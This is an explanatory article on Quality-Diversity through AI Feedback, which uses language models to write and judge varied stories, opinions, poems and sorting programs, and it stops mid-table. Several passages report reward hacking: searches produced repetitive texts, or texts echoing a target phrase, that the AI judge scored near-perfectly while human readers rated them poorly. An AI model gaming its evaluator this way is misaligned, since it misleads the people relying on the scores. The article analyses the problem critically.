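# Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF): language models as writers and judges in a search for varied texts

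## How QDAIF searches for varied, good texts

Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF) is a method for producing good texts that differ from one another. Language models write new texts and judge them, scoring each text's quality and deciding what kind of text it is. An archive keeps the best text found so far of each kind. The "AI feedback" in the name refers to the language model's judgments, which are used in place of a human's.

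QDAIF addresses the tendency of language models to give similar answers to repeated requests. This is a problem for a writer who wants to choose among several short stories, say a good romance, a good horror story and something in between. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then a leading model, a hundred times for a creative program that sorts a list of numbers, and 95 of the programs used the same textbook procedure, bubble sort. Repeated requests for an award-winning poem also left many combinations of genre and tone without a single poem.

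### Who made it, and when

CarperAI, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha developed QDAIF together. CarperAI, a research group that released open-source software for language models, published the first account of the method on its blog in May 2023. Stability AI is the company that released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, published an edited version of the post the same month.

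According to Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, Herbie Bradley and Joel Lehman led the project. Andrew Dai, then at Aleph Alpha, built the experiments on opinions and short stories. These ran on the company's Luminous models and provide most of the evidence. Bradley built the poetry experiments. Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, who had all worked on evolutionary search for years, contributed the early ideas.

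A preprint followed in October 2023, then a workshop paper at the NeurIPS conference that year. The final paper, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2024), had ten authors and appeared at the ICLR conference. According to the NeurIPS abstract, QDAIF covered more of the search space with good texts than rival methods "in all but one creative writing domain". The main claim is slightly broader in the ICLR abstract, which doesn't mention an exception.

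### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for the best example of each of many kinds, whereas most search algorithms look for one best answer. QDAIF builds on MAP-Elites, a widely used quality-diversity algorithm. Mouret and Clune (2015) explain it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, using robot design as an example. The user picks a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few traits that should vary across designs, such as height and weight. Each trait is called a diversity axis. The algorithm divides every axis into intervals to form a grid, called the archive, whose cells are called bins.

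MAP-Elites starts by placing some random designs in the bins where they belong. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied bin at random and take the design in it.
2. Make a new design from it, by a random change or by mixing it with another design.
3. Measure the new design's performance and its traits.
4. Go to the bin for those traits. If the bin is empty, or if its occupant performs worse, the new design moves in and any old occupant goes.

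A tall, heavy robot can therefore stay in the archive even if a short, light one is faster. Mouret and Clune take this reasoning from an earlier paper by Lehman and Stanley, who compared a single contest among all designs to making bacteria and butterflies race against bears.

Searching for all the kinds at once can also improve the results for each, since a changed copy of a design from one bin may be the best yet for another. In a test on small neural networks, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen winners and found that it often passed through many regions of the grid. MAP-Elites also beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm at finding the single best network. Mouret and Clune suspected that the task favoured MAP-Elites, because steady improvement on it tends to lead to dead ends, and they described the paper as a preliminary draft. They warned that some bins may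 stay empty, either because no design with those traits can exist or because the search fails to find one. The share of bins that hold at least one item is called the coverage.

Step 3 was difficult for creative writing. Software can compute a robot's height and weight, but nobody has a comparable formula for a story's genre or mood. A program that counted words like "blood" and "kiss" would misclassify many stories. Some researchers had replaced hand-written measures with models that predict a design's traits, but these need training data from each new problem. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to search for varied images of faces. Others had used AI feedback to train a model, as in Constitutional AI, or to revise a single text, as in Self-Refine. Bradley, Dai and their co-authors used AI feedback to measure both the quality and the kind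 of a text, by asking a language model questions in ordinary English.

### Language models as a source of variation

Step 2 is also awkward for text. Changing letters at random in a story or a program nearly always produces nonsense. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make the changes. As the survey *From Text to Life* (2024) explains, they trained it on online code repositories, where programmers log each modification with a note on what it does. The model could then edit a program roughly as a person would. Combined with MAP-Elites, it produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which built a walking robot in Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulator. The diversity axes were still the robot's height, width and mass.

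The following year, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, including Bradley and Lehman, introduced a simpler technique in *Language Model Crossover* (2023). Language model crossover (LMX) needs no special training. It places a few existing texts one after another in a prompt and has the model continue. Because the model has learned to predict what comes next, it tends to add another text of the same sort, with features of the earlier ones. The name comes from evolutionary computing, where "crossover" means producing offspring from more than one parent.

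Meyerson and his co-authors first tested LMX on strings of ones and zeros and found that the offspring resembled their parents. When the parents were close to all ones, the new strings were closer to all ones than to all zeros, and the reverse held for parents close to all zeros. Three examples in the prompt were enough for a fairly small model to produce valid new strings reliably. On a toy problem, evolving a string of ten ones, LMX succeeded in 16 of 20 runs and ordinary crossover in all 20, so there is little reason to use a language model where a simple operator already works.

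For sentences, the same team took three gloomy quotations and used MAP-Elites to search for cheerful versions at every distance from the original wording. Drawing parents from the growing archive gave significantly higher scores than writing the same number of sentences from the original quotations alone. The team chose parents either from anywhere in the archive or with a preference for neighbouring bins. QDAIF uses the second method, LMX-Near. The evidence for preferring it is thin, since it did significantly better on only one of the three quotations.

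The QDAIF experiments build on OpenELM, an open-source Python library that CarperAI released in January 2023. Meyerson's team also used OpenELM's version of Sodarace.

### One round of QDAIF

In the story experiments, every text is meant to be about a suspicious spy and a rich politician. The team wrote three seed texts by hand to start the search. In one, a spy called Dave arrives at a member of parliament's party in a tacky shirt and star-shaped glasses. For a second set of experiments, on opinions about eating vegetables, the three seeds were favourable, hostile and neutral, so the search began with a text from each part of the axis.

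The writing model was Luminous-base, which has 13 billion parameters. Its prompt held three example texts, each under a one-line heading labeling it a random example of that kind of text, and the model added a fourth. The new text could be at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) for stories and 50 for opinions, so the stories were a few sentences long. The examples came from the seeds for the first 50 rounds and from the archive after that. A run lasted 2,000 rounds with one new text in each, or 5,000 rounds when there were two diversity axes.

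The search favours quality and variety only through the choice of which texts to keep in the archive, because those texts become the examples in later prompts. No one tells this model to write a horror story or to improve on the examples.

The judge was a larger Luminous model with 70 billion parameters. The team finetuned it on large collections of instructions and answers so that it would respond to a request instead of just continuing the text. On standard tests, its accuracy at classifying sentiment as favourable or hostile rose from 60% to 96%. On a harder test, which asks whether one statement follows from another, its accuracy rose from 34%, about the level of guessing, to only 58%.

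For each new text it answers one question about quality and one for each diversity axis:

| Experiment | Quality question (yes or no) | Diversity question |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Is the text closely related to the topic of whether someone likes eating vegetables and plant-based foods, and why? | Is the sentiment "positive" or "negative"? |
| Stories, by genre | Is this a high-quality short story with a suspicious spy and a rich politician? | Is the genre "horror" or "romance"? |
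| Stories, by ending | The same as for genre | Is it a "happy ending" or a "tragedy"? |

The story question also defines high quality as good flow, an interesting plot, and no repeated sentences, stray titles or web addresses. The question for opinions covers only the topic. In the opinion results, a dull and repetitive paragraph about broccoli can therefore earn a high "quality" score.

The team tried other versions of the loop. One starts without seed texts, using texts the model writes when given only the heading. In another, LMX-Replace, the archive stores each text with the three examples that produced it, and the next prompt replaces only one of those examples.

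### From an answer to a number

The archive needs a number between 0 and 1 for each question, and a one-word answer is too coarse. But a language model does not simply produce a word. It first assigns a probability to every possible next word, and QDAIF uses those probabilities. Bradley and colleagues describe the score as coming from the log probability of one answer versus the other, while Aleph Alpha describes a "normalized probability". Both descriptions fit this formula, here for genre:

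$$s = \frac{p(\text{romance})}{p(\text{romance}) + p(\text{horror})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \log p(\text{romance}) - \log p(\text{horror})$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.60 to "romance", 0.045 to "horror", and the rest to other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.045), or 0.93. A score near 1 means romance, one near 0 means horror, and 0.5 means the judge assigns the two answers equal probability. The quality score works the same way with "yes" and "no".

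The scores printed beside the team's sample texts support this reading. Several values recur, including 0.500, 0.562, 0.622, 0.679 and 0.731, which the formula gives when *d* is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The number is the judge's confidence in an answer, so a story at 0.93 is not 93% romantic. A quality score of 0.99 means that the judge is surer of its "yes" than at 0.90, not necessarily that the prose is better.

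The film-review experiments in the May 2023 post had instead measured quality by using a separate model to compute how close each text was in meaning to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". Some winning texts were little more than that phrase, an example of reward hacking (raising a score without producing what it is meant to measure).

### Twenty unequal bins

MAP-Elites normally cuts an axis into equal intervals. Bradley and his co-authors found that the judge's scores did not move evenly with what a reader would notice, so they made the bins narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. On a single axis there are 20, numbered 0 to 19, and the upper half of the scale mirrors the lower:

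| Width of each bin | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Bins 0 to 3, scores up to 0.02 | Bins 16 to 19, scores from 0.98 |
| 0.01 | Bins 4 to 6, up to 0.05 | Bins 13 to 15, from 0.95 |
| 0.05 | Bin 7, up to 0.10 | Bin 12, from 0.90 |
| 0.10 | Bin 8, up to 0.20 | Bin 11, from 0.80 |
| 0.30 | Bin 9, up to 0.50 | Bin 10, from 0.50 |

Seven bins lie below 0.05 and seven above 0.95, while only two cover the range from 0.20 to 0.80. For searches with two axes, the team divided each axis into ten bins, again of unequal width, which gave 100 cells.

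The bins are less uneven when measured in *d*, because the same change in *d* moves a score less as the score gets closer to 0 or 1. The bin from 0.50 to 0.80 covers sixty times as wide a range of scores as the one from 0.99 to 0.995, but only twice as wide a range of *d*.

To sum up an archive in one figure, the team uses the QD score, a standard measure in the field. It is the quality of the best text in each bin, added up over all the bins, with an empty bin counting as zero:

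$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{b} q_b$$

Since quality cannot exceed 1, the maximum is 20 for one axis and 100 for two. An invented example shows how the score moves. Bin 12, which runs from 0.90 to 0.95, holds a story of quality 0.70, and bin 9 is empty. Three new stories arrive in turn:

| New story | Romance score | Bin | Quality | What happens | Change in QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.93 | 12 | 0.85 | Replaces the story at 0.70 | +0.15 |
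| Second | 0.30 | 9 | 0.60 | Fills the empty bin | +0.60 |
| Third | 0.91 | 12 | 0.80 | Rejected, as bin 12 now holds 0.85 | 0 |

The weakest of the three stories adds the most to the QD score, while the third adds nothing, even though it is better than the second. QDAIF is designed to work this way, but as a result a full archive of middling texts can have the same QD score as a half-empty archive of excellent ones.

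The first story's bin also depends on where the edges are set. With 20 equal bins, each 0.05 wide, the story would go into bin 18, near the romance end of the scale. The unequal grid puts it in bin 12, near the middle.

### Does the spacing matter?

In tests, unequal bins gave a significantly higher QD score than equal bins for opinions, but a significantly lower one for story genre. With equal bins, most of the opinion texts fell at the two ends, and the middle bin stayed empty. The horror half of the story grid had too few good stories when the bins were unequal, and most new texts fell in the middle. Seven of those unequal bins are for romance scores below 0.05, which indicate clear horror, and the judge may seldom score short stories about a spy and a politician that low.

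"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" attributes this to the judge's probabilities following genre more evenly than they follow sentiment. It still kept unequal bins as the default for both, partly because they gave more striking stories at the extremes. With unequal bins, the story at the horror end has someone planning to poison the politician and make a stew of his organs, and at the romance end the spy and the politician are secretly in love. With equal bins, the horror end has a burglary at a heavily guarded mansion, and the romance end has a politician who catches his wife spying on him.

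The two QD scores in such a test measure slightly different things, because the bin edges determine which stories count as different kinds. Stories at 0.96 and 0.99 compete for one place in the grid with equal bins but hold separate places in the grid with unequal bins. Any result that QDAIF reports therefore depends on the choice of bins, and a QD score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

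For poems and programs, the team had GPT-4 judge each text by picking labels from a list, such as "haiku" or "limerick" for a poem's genre and "happy" or "dark" for its tone. Each combination of labels is a bin, so nobody has to decide how to space the bin edges, though someone still has to write the list. GPT-4 also rated quality from 1 to 10. Ties are common with so few possible ratings, and a new poem that ties with the one already in its bin has a 50% chance of replacing it.

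## Results on opinions, stories, poems and programs, as scored by models

An archive is worth keeping only if it leads to better collections of texts than simpler methods produce. To test this for opinions and stories, the team behind *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* compared QDAIF with four baselines. All five methods used the same writing model and started from the same seed texts. They differed in where the examples in the next prompt came from:

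| Method | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Fixed examples | The seed texts, always in the same order |
| Shuffled examples | The seed texts in a random order |
| Random search | Texts from a pool that starts with the seeds and keeps everything the model writes |
| Quality-only search | Texts from a pool that keeps only the 100 the judge rates highest |
| QDAIF | Texts from the archive, which keeps the best of each kind |

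The judge model scored every text that each method wrote, and the team computed all the QD scores on the same grid. A method without an archive therefore still got credit for the best text it wrote in each bin. The comparison tests whether drawing examples from an archive improves the writing.

The team ran each method five times, with 2,000 new texts per run. An appendix gives 5,000 for the grid with two axes.

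### Opinions and stories

QDAIF had the highest average QD score in all four settings: opinions by sentiment, stories by genre, stories by ending, and stories by genre and ending together. Its lead over every baseline was significant, based on 95% confidence intervals. The paper shows these scores in charts and gives few exact values, but an appendix lists standard QDAIF's score for stories by genre and ending as 84.09 ± 1.91 out of 100.

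Random search did worst overall. It kept poor texts along with good ones, and the poor ones went into later prompts and led to more poor texts. With fixed or shuffled examples, the model kept reusing the ideas and phrases of the seed texts and sometimes copied whole passages.

More surprisingly, quality-only search did not significantly beat the two methods that rely only on the seed texts, even though it selects for the same quality ratings that are summed to give the QD score. Its later texts scored higher but used similar phrases and styles, so they competed for the same few bins.

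QDAIF also tended to fill more bins, although some methods filled every bin in every run, so QDAIF could not fill more than they did. For opinions and for stories binned by ending, its best single text often beat the best one from quality-only search. This fits Mouret and Clune's argument that a text from one bin can lead to a better one in another. On the two-axis grid, however, quality-only search more often found the better single text. QDAIF has 100 bins to fill there, which leaves fewer rounds to improve each one.

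In the team's example from the two-axis grid, the baselines wrote predictable stories in which the spy "pulled out a knife and stabbed" the politician, while in a QDAIF story the spy "transformed into the monster and killed everyone".

The team also varied parts of QDAIF. A larger writing model did not raise the QD score. On story genre, models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about equally well, and one with 70 billion levelled off at a lower score. Starting without seed texts gave a somewhat lower score, within the margin of error, but results on story genre varied widely from run to run. LMX-Replace, which changes one example at a time, scored about the same as the standard method.

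### Variety without quality

Quality-only search shows that selecting for quality is not enough. The team added two more baselines to test whether selecting for variety would be enough.

One compares each new text with those already in the pool using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that rises when two texts share many words in the same order. It rejects the new text if its similarity to any of them is above 0.7. The rule comes from Self-Instruct, a 2022 method for generating varied training instructions.

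The other is novelty search, an older algorithm by Lehman and Stanley that rewards a candidate only for being different, measured here along the judge's diversity axes. It computes a new text's average distance from its 15 nearest neighbours in the pool and adds the text if that distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises after the algorithm adds several texts in a row and falls after a long series of rejections. To keep the comparison fair, the team first stretched the axes so that QDAIF's unequal bins became equally wide.

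Each baseline also had a version with a quality filter, which admits a text only if the judge rates it above 0.8.

Word overlap alone filled more bins than several of the first baselines, but it got low QD scores, and its best texts were among the weakest. Avoiding repeated words makes texts differ but does not ensure that they are good. Adding the filter raised the method's QD score significantly.

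Novelty search did better without a filter, except on the two-axis story grid. Without the filter, it tended to beat the baselines that ignore variety, and it significantly outscored quality-only search on that grid. With the filter, it ended within QDAIF's range on the grid, although it improved more slowly at first and varied more from run to run.

These results support the team's view that a search needs both quality and diversity, though the support is stronger for some methods than for others. The filter clearly mattered for word overlap but made little difference for novelty search in three of the four settings, perhaps because the scoring picks out the best text in each bin anyway. The strongest alternative to QDAIF used the same axes and quality ratings but no archive.

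### Poems

GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems. The grid had 25 bins, combining five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) with five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). GPT-4 rated quality from 1 to 10, so the maximum QD score was 250.

Because GPT-4 follows instructions, the team replaced language model crossover with a rewriting step. GPT-4 receives a poem from the archive and a request for a new one, inspired by it, with a different genre and tone. The search starts from a short seed poem about green fields under a grey, rainy sky. Each method wrote 200 poems per run, in three runs:

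| Method | What GPT-4 does | QD score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Writes an award-winning poem, with no genre or tone specified | 76 | 67 to 85 |
| Rewriting the seed | Rewrites the seed poem every time | 99 | 72 to 117 |
| QDAIF | Rewrites a poem from the archive | 130 | 118 to 145 |

As the middle row shows, asking for a rewrite in a different genre and tone adds 23 points over plain requests, and drawing the poem to rewrite from a growing archive adds another 31. The team reports a significant result (*p* ≤ 0.05) on a test that compares the ranking of the runs. With three runs on each side, 0.05 is the lowest value a one-sided version of this test can give, and it requires every QDAIF run to beat every run of its rival. QDAIF's lead was larger when GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, wrote the poems and GPT-4 judged them.

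Most of the gain probably comes from filling more bins. If the poems in filled bins average about 8.5, a score of 130 means roughly 15 of the 25 bins are filled, and a score of 76 means about 9. Limericks were a particular gap because GPT-4 seldom wrote them when asked only for a different genre.

To fill the gaps, the team tried a guided version of QDAIF, which picks a genre and tone at random and asks GPT-4 to rewrite the parent poem to match, for example as a dark hymn. A user who can name the genre and tone can also ask for such a poem directly, without a search. When the team tested direct requests for randomly chosen combinations, they scored about as well as guided QDAIF, and both methods easily covered the 25 bins.

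This tie weakens the case for QDAIF wherever a capable model can follow a description of each bin. In earlier runs with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, guided QDAIF scored higher than direct requests and left fewer bins empty (three), but that advantage disappeared with the June version. The story experiments lack such a comparison because no baseline prompted the model for a horror story or a romance. Direct requests might have worked badly with the Luminous writing model, which continued a list of examples, but an instruction-following model could have followed them.

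The team replies that rewriting carries imagery from one poem to the next, which direct requests cannot do. In one chain, the seed poem's "fields of green waves" become "verdant, somber seas" in a dark hymn, and the grey sky becomes a "canopy of ashen gloom". A writer with a draft may well prefer variations on it to unrelated poems. However, the QD score does not measure this benefit, and the evidence for it is a handful of examples. Inherited imagery also makes the poems more alike. Emerald fields, rain and whispering winds recur in many of the sample poems, and in a chain written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, several successive poems include the same line about "fields of emerald".

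GPT-4's labels also need some caution. Its quality ratings were fairly stable, with repeated ratings of one poem differing by no more than a point. But it classified a three-line poem as a romantic sonnet and rated it 7 out of 10, though a sonnet has fourteen lines. GPT-4 is asked to pick the closest genre on a list, so even a poem that fits none of them gets a label and can fill a bin.

The workshop abstract of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reported that QDAIF did better than methods without quality-diversity search in all but one writing domain. The final abstract dropped the exception, and neither version names the domain or explains the change. The final paper's results for opinions and stories support the broader claim, but for poems, guided QDAIF only matched direct requests, which are also a method without quality-diversity search.

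### A sorting program

The team also tried one programming task from HumanEval, a standard collection of coding problems. The program must sort a list of numbers in ascending order if the sum of the first and last is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The team barred Python's built-in sorting functions, so GPT-4 had to write the sorting procedure itself.

The grid had three labels for difficulty ("easy to read", "moderate abstraction" and "highly optimized") and three for efficiency (favouring speed, favouring memory, or balanced). QDAIF started from a bubble sort program and asked GPT-4 to rewrite programs from the archive with a different approach. The baseline asked for a creative solution each time. Each method produced 100 programs:

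| | QDAIF | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| QD score, out of 90 | 47 | 43 |
| Bins filled, out of 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct programs | 77 | 78 |
| Programs using something other than bubble sort | 53 | 5 |

The QD scores are close, with a gap of 4 points across six filled bins. That is less than one point per program, and GPT-4's ratings of a single poem could differ by that much. Neither method filled any "highly optimized" bin.

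The last row shows a much larger difference. QDAIF's programs included 20 insertion sorts, 19 quicksorts, 12 selection sorts and 2 merge sorts, with almost no loss in correctness. QDAIF produced this variety even though the type of algorithm was not one of the diversity axes.

The archive's contribution is less clear. The rewriting prompt gives GPT-4 a program with an instruction to take a different approach, which by itself should discourage another bubble sort. For poems, the team measured the effect of rewriting alone by having GPT-4 rewrite the seed poem every time. The programming experiment has no such control and covers only one problem.

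### Choosing the axes

QDAIF varies texts only along the axes that someone has named. A search from horror to romance will not try out first-person narration unless the user adds it as an axis. The team therefore tried five other axes for the spy and politician stories, with one run each:

| Axis | QD score, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Spy as hero or politician as hero | 19.6 |
| Historical or science fiction | 18.9 |
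| For adults or for children | 17.7 |
| Third person or first person | 16.6 |
| Poetic or formal | 12.7 |

Each result in this table comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But the low score for the poetic axis reflects a visible failure, since many bins at the poetic end stayed empty. One of the few texts there, a list of phrases like "a walk of memories, a walk of grace", had a quality score of only 0.12. The team suggests the seed texts may not have been poetic enough to lead the model in that direction.

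Some stories have faults that their high quality scores don't reflect. The topic calls for both a spy and a politician, but many stories on the hero axis include only the one who is the hero. One hero-spy story with a quality score of 0.99 ends with the title and author of a John le Carré novel, although the judge's instructions list stray titles as a fault. On the historical axis, a story near the historical end also scored 0.99, but it has no recognizable period setting, and much of it repeats, almost word for word, a seed text that the team lists for other experiments.

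A user may also think of a new axis only after seeing some results. To imitate this, the team ran the story search on one axis for 1,000 rounds, then added the other axis for another 1,000. Whether it began with genre or ending, the search came close to the QD score of one that used both axes throughout, and did significantly better than one that stayed on a single axis. Its best story was also more often better than the best from the full two-axis search. Replacing one axis with the other halfway helped when the switch was from ending to genre, but not when it was from genre to ending.

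The experiment shows that adding an axis after the search has begun does little harm to the results. People still chose both axes in advance. The team proposes having a language model suggest new axes during the search, but this experiment does not test whether its suggestions would be useful.

### The search and the score share a judge

The most serious objection to these results is that they are circular. QDAIF keeps a text when the judge rates it highly for its bin, and the QD score adds up the same judge's ratings over the same bins, so QDAIF ought to score well. Fixed examples, shuffled examples and random search don't use the judge while they run. Quality-only search uses the judge's quality ratings but not its ratings on the diversity axes.

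In the experiment with added axes, QDAIF did significantly worse when it searched on one axis but was scored on two than when the second axis was added halfway through the search. Some of its lead over the baselines must likewise come from searching on the axes used for scoring.

This is partly the point of the method, since a search should use what the user asks for, such as stories ranging from horror to romance. Novelty search is a fairer comparison because it also uses the judge's axes, and its filtered version uses the quality ratings as well. QDAIF still did better in most settings, though the results were close on the two-axis story grid.

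But the comparison with novelty search does not show whether the judge is right. If the judge overrates a certain kind of text, any method that happens to write one gains, because the QD score counts the highest-rated text in each bin. QDAIF gains more, because it also uses the overrated text as an example in later prompts. The count of sorting algorithms avoids this problem because it does not depend on GPT-4's ratings. The team asked human readers to judge the opinions and stories.

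## Whether human readers agreed with the models

Six people, all co-authors of the paper or selected colleagues, rated texts from these experiments. They worked blind, seeing only the texts and the rating instructions. The texts came in 28 sets of five, each set from one run of one method. Two people rated each text independently, making 280 ratings.

Readers scored each text's quality from 1 to 5, considering its flow, its plot, any repetition and how well it fit the topic. They also gave each text one of three labels. For stories by genre, the labels were horror, romance, and neutral for texts that showed no sign of either.

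The five texts in a set came from bins 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19, or from the nearest filled bin if one of those was empty. The study covered opinions, stories by genre and stories by ending, but left out the poems, the programs and the two-axis story grid. The blinding may have been imperfect, because texts written from fixed examples often reuse names from the seed texts, such as Dave and Joanne, and a co-author could have recognized those names.

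### The human QD score

To compare sets, the team computed a human QD score. It takes the average quality rating for each label that a reader used, adds these averages together, and divides by 15, the highest possible total for three labels:

$$\text{Human QD score} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{\ell} \bar{r}_{\ell}$$

Here $\bar{r}_{\ell}$ is the mean rating of the texts with label $\ell$, and a label that the reader never used adds zero to the score. The published figure is the average of the two readers' scores.

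If the horror stories in a set average 4, the neutral ones 3 and the romances 5, the score is 12/15, or 0.80. With no neutral story, it would be 9/15, or 0.60. Adding a neutral story with the lowest rating would raise that to 0.67, so a missing label lowers the score more than a bad text does.

### A near tie with fixed examples

| Method | Opinions | Stories by genre | Stories by ending | Average | Mean quality |
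|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.772 | 3.9 |
| Fixed examples | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.767 | 4.1 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.500 | 0.696 | 3.5 |
| Quality-only search | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 3.5 |
| Random search | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.533 | 0.606 | 3.3 |

QDAIF scored significantly higher than all four baselines with the judge model, but with human readers it tied with the simple method of showing the writing model the same three seed texts every time. The two methods' reader scores differed by 0.005, which is less than a tenth of a rating point spread over three labels. Readers also rated the texts from the simple method slightly higher for quality.

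The method using fixed examples scored highest on opinions, with a perfect score, while QDAIF beat only random search there. Shuffled examples scored highest on story genre, and QDAIF scored highest on story endings.

Each method's average comes from just 15 texts, five from a single run in each column, so a single label can change the ranking. In one fixed-example story, a politician hires a spy to seduce his wife, and the spy is caught. One reader called the ending a tragedy and scored the set 0.73. The other called it neutral, so found no tragedy in the set, and scored it 0.57. The overall average for fixed examples would have risen to about 0.81, well above QDAIF's, if both had called the ending a tragedy, and fallen to about 0.73 if both had called it neutral.

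QDAIF's best result, 0.933 on story endings, also shows that a set of stories can score well with little variety in plot. In three of the five stories, a rich politician hires a spy to steal something, the politician's son recognizes the spy, and someone calls the police. The spy is executed in one story, is charged with treason in another, and escapes in the third. Both readers gave all three stories 5 out of 5. The search was meant to vary the endings, and it did, but it did not produce five different stories.

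Reaching the far ends of an axis also doesn't raise the human score. In the genre sets, QDAIF was the only one of the five methods to fill the most extreme horror bin, with the story about making a stew of the politician's organs. Readers rated that story 2 out of 5, but gave 4.5 to the nearest story from shuffled examples, about a ghoul who spies on a mansion. Both readers labeled the ghoul story horror too.

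The study sampled only five of the 20 bins and grouped the results under three labels, so it can't rule out that QDAIF fills more bins with good texts. But it gives no evidence that QDAIF beats fixed examples. There is stronger evidence that QDAIF beats random search, since it scored higher on all three kinds of text, though by only 0.017 on opinions.

### Agreement on labels

The judge was more reliable at identifying the kind of text. To compare its labels with the readers', the team counted bins 0 to 8 as one label, 9 and 10 as neutral, and 11 to 19 as the other.

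| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One reader with the other | 73% |
| Judge with a reader | 73% |
| Judge with the readers, where both readers agreed | 82% |
| Judge with the readers, where both chose the same non-neutral label | 95% |

The language model judge agreed with a human reader as often as two readers agreed with each other. Random guessing among the three labels would match a reader's label about a third of the time. When both readers labeled a text a clear romance or a clear tragedy, the judge almost always gave it the same label.

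These rates come mostly from texts that the judge model scored with high confidence. On the unequal grid, bins 0, 6, 13 and 19 all lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, so normally only one text in five came from the range between, where the scores were less certain. Some texts from bins 6 and 13 still got a neutral label from one of the readers.

Some disagreements come from ambiguity in the question itself. One opinion praises vegetables and fruit but calls tofu and seitan boring. The judge scored it as negative, while both readers called it positive, perhaps because they were thinking mainly of vegetables. Whether an ending seems tragic can also depend on whose side the reader takes. In one story, a spy kills a politician with a bomb and escapes, which is tragic for the politician but not for the spy.

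The two readers agreed less about quality. Their ratings of a text differed by 0.9 points on average, by two points in 15% of cases and by three points in 5%. The 0.2-point difference in mean quality between QDAIF and fixed examples is small by comparison.

### High scores for poor texts

The abstract of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports "reasonable agreement between AI and human evaluation". Over most of the quality scale, texts that the judge scored higher also tended to get higher ratings from readers. At the top of the scale, between 0.995 and 1, the judge's score no longer tracked the readers' ratings. The team suspects reward hacking, meaning that the search raised the score without improving the texts.

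The opinion sets show the effect clearly:

| Bin | Fixed examples: judge | Fixed examples: readers | QDAIF: judge | QDAIF: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 5.0 | 0.997 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 5.0 | 0.995 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.940 | 5.0 | 0.998 | 2.5 |
| 13 | 0.905 | 5.0 | 0.998 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 0.991 | 5.0 | 0.999 | 2.5 |

In all five bins, the judge scored QDAIF's text higher, but the readers preferred the text from fixed examples. The text with the judge's highest score, 0.999, says three times that the writer would rather eat vegetables and plant-based foods than meat at a restaurant. Another makes a single point about scrambled eggs three times.

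The judge's question for opinions covered only the topic, so the judge was not exactly wrong about these texts. Readers were also told to consider repetition and flow. Much of the gap on opinions therefore probably comes from a poorly chosen question, which the search exploited.

That explanation doesn't apply to the stories, because there the judge was asked about the quality of the writing. It still gave very high scores to some poor texts, most often when the search started without seed texts.

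### What the seed texts contributed

Starting without seed texts barely changed QDAIF's QD score when the model judged the texts, but the QD score from human ratings fell by half, from 0.772 to 0.383, and mean quality fell from 3.9 to 2.2.

The worst set was for story genre. Four of its five texts are short notices praising a story, rather than stories themselves. A typical notice mentions a spook and a wealthy politician, then adds, "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense." The judge scored that notice 0.995. Both readers gave all four notices the lowest rating, 1. In the opinion set, every text repeated the heading from the writing model's prompt and the opinion before it. The judge scored all five at 0.993 or higher, but the readers' average rating was 2 or lower for each.

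Seed texts seem to restrain the search by starting it among plausible stories, where the judge's scores are more useful. Without them, the search can settle on strange texts that the judge overrates. The fixed-example method keeps using the seed texts throughout, which may explain why readers liked its results so much.

The restraint mattered less with LMX-Replace, the version that changes one example in the prompt at a time. Its human QD score was 0.763 with seed texts and 0.540 without them. On opinions, it scored higher without them, at 0.833 against 0.739, and also beat standard QDAIF's 0.617. On stories, it did much worse without them. All five texts in the story-endings set begin with the title of John le Carré's *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. The judge scored them between 0.977 and 0.996, while readers gave them average ratings of 2 to 3.

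### Judging by similarity

QDAIF relies on questions because an earlier measure, based on text embeddings, was easier to reward-hack. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The film-review experiment of May 2023 used embeddings to compare each review with the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'".

The quality measure scores texts by their similarity to a phrase describing a review, so the phrase itself would score highest. According to Aleph Alpha's post, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the bin for the most positive reviews held the sentence "This is review for the movie Die Hard" by round 500. A second experiment used the same quality measure on a grid of 400 bins, with one axis for sentiment and another for whether the review discusses the film's characters. QDAIF's QD score there was 136,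 compared with 42 for a baseline, but because the score is based on similarity to the phrase, it doesn't measure how many of the texts were real reviews.

The team later tested embeddings directly against questions on the opinion task. In the embedding version, quality meant similarity to "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and sentiment depended on whether a text was closer to a phrase describing a positive piece or a negative one. The team ran both versions in four matched setups:

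| Setup | Embeddings: human QD score | Questions: human QD score | Embeddings: mean quality | Questions: mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no seed texts | 0.242 | 0.350 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Standard, seed texts | 0.308 | 0.617 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
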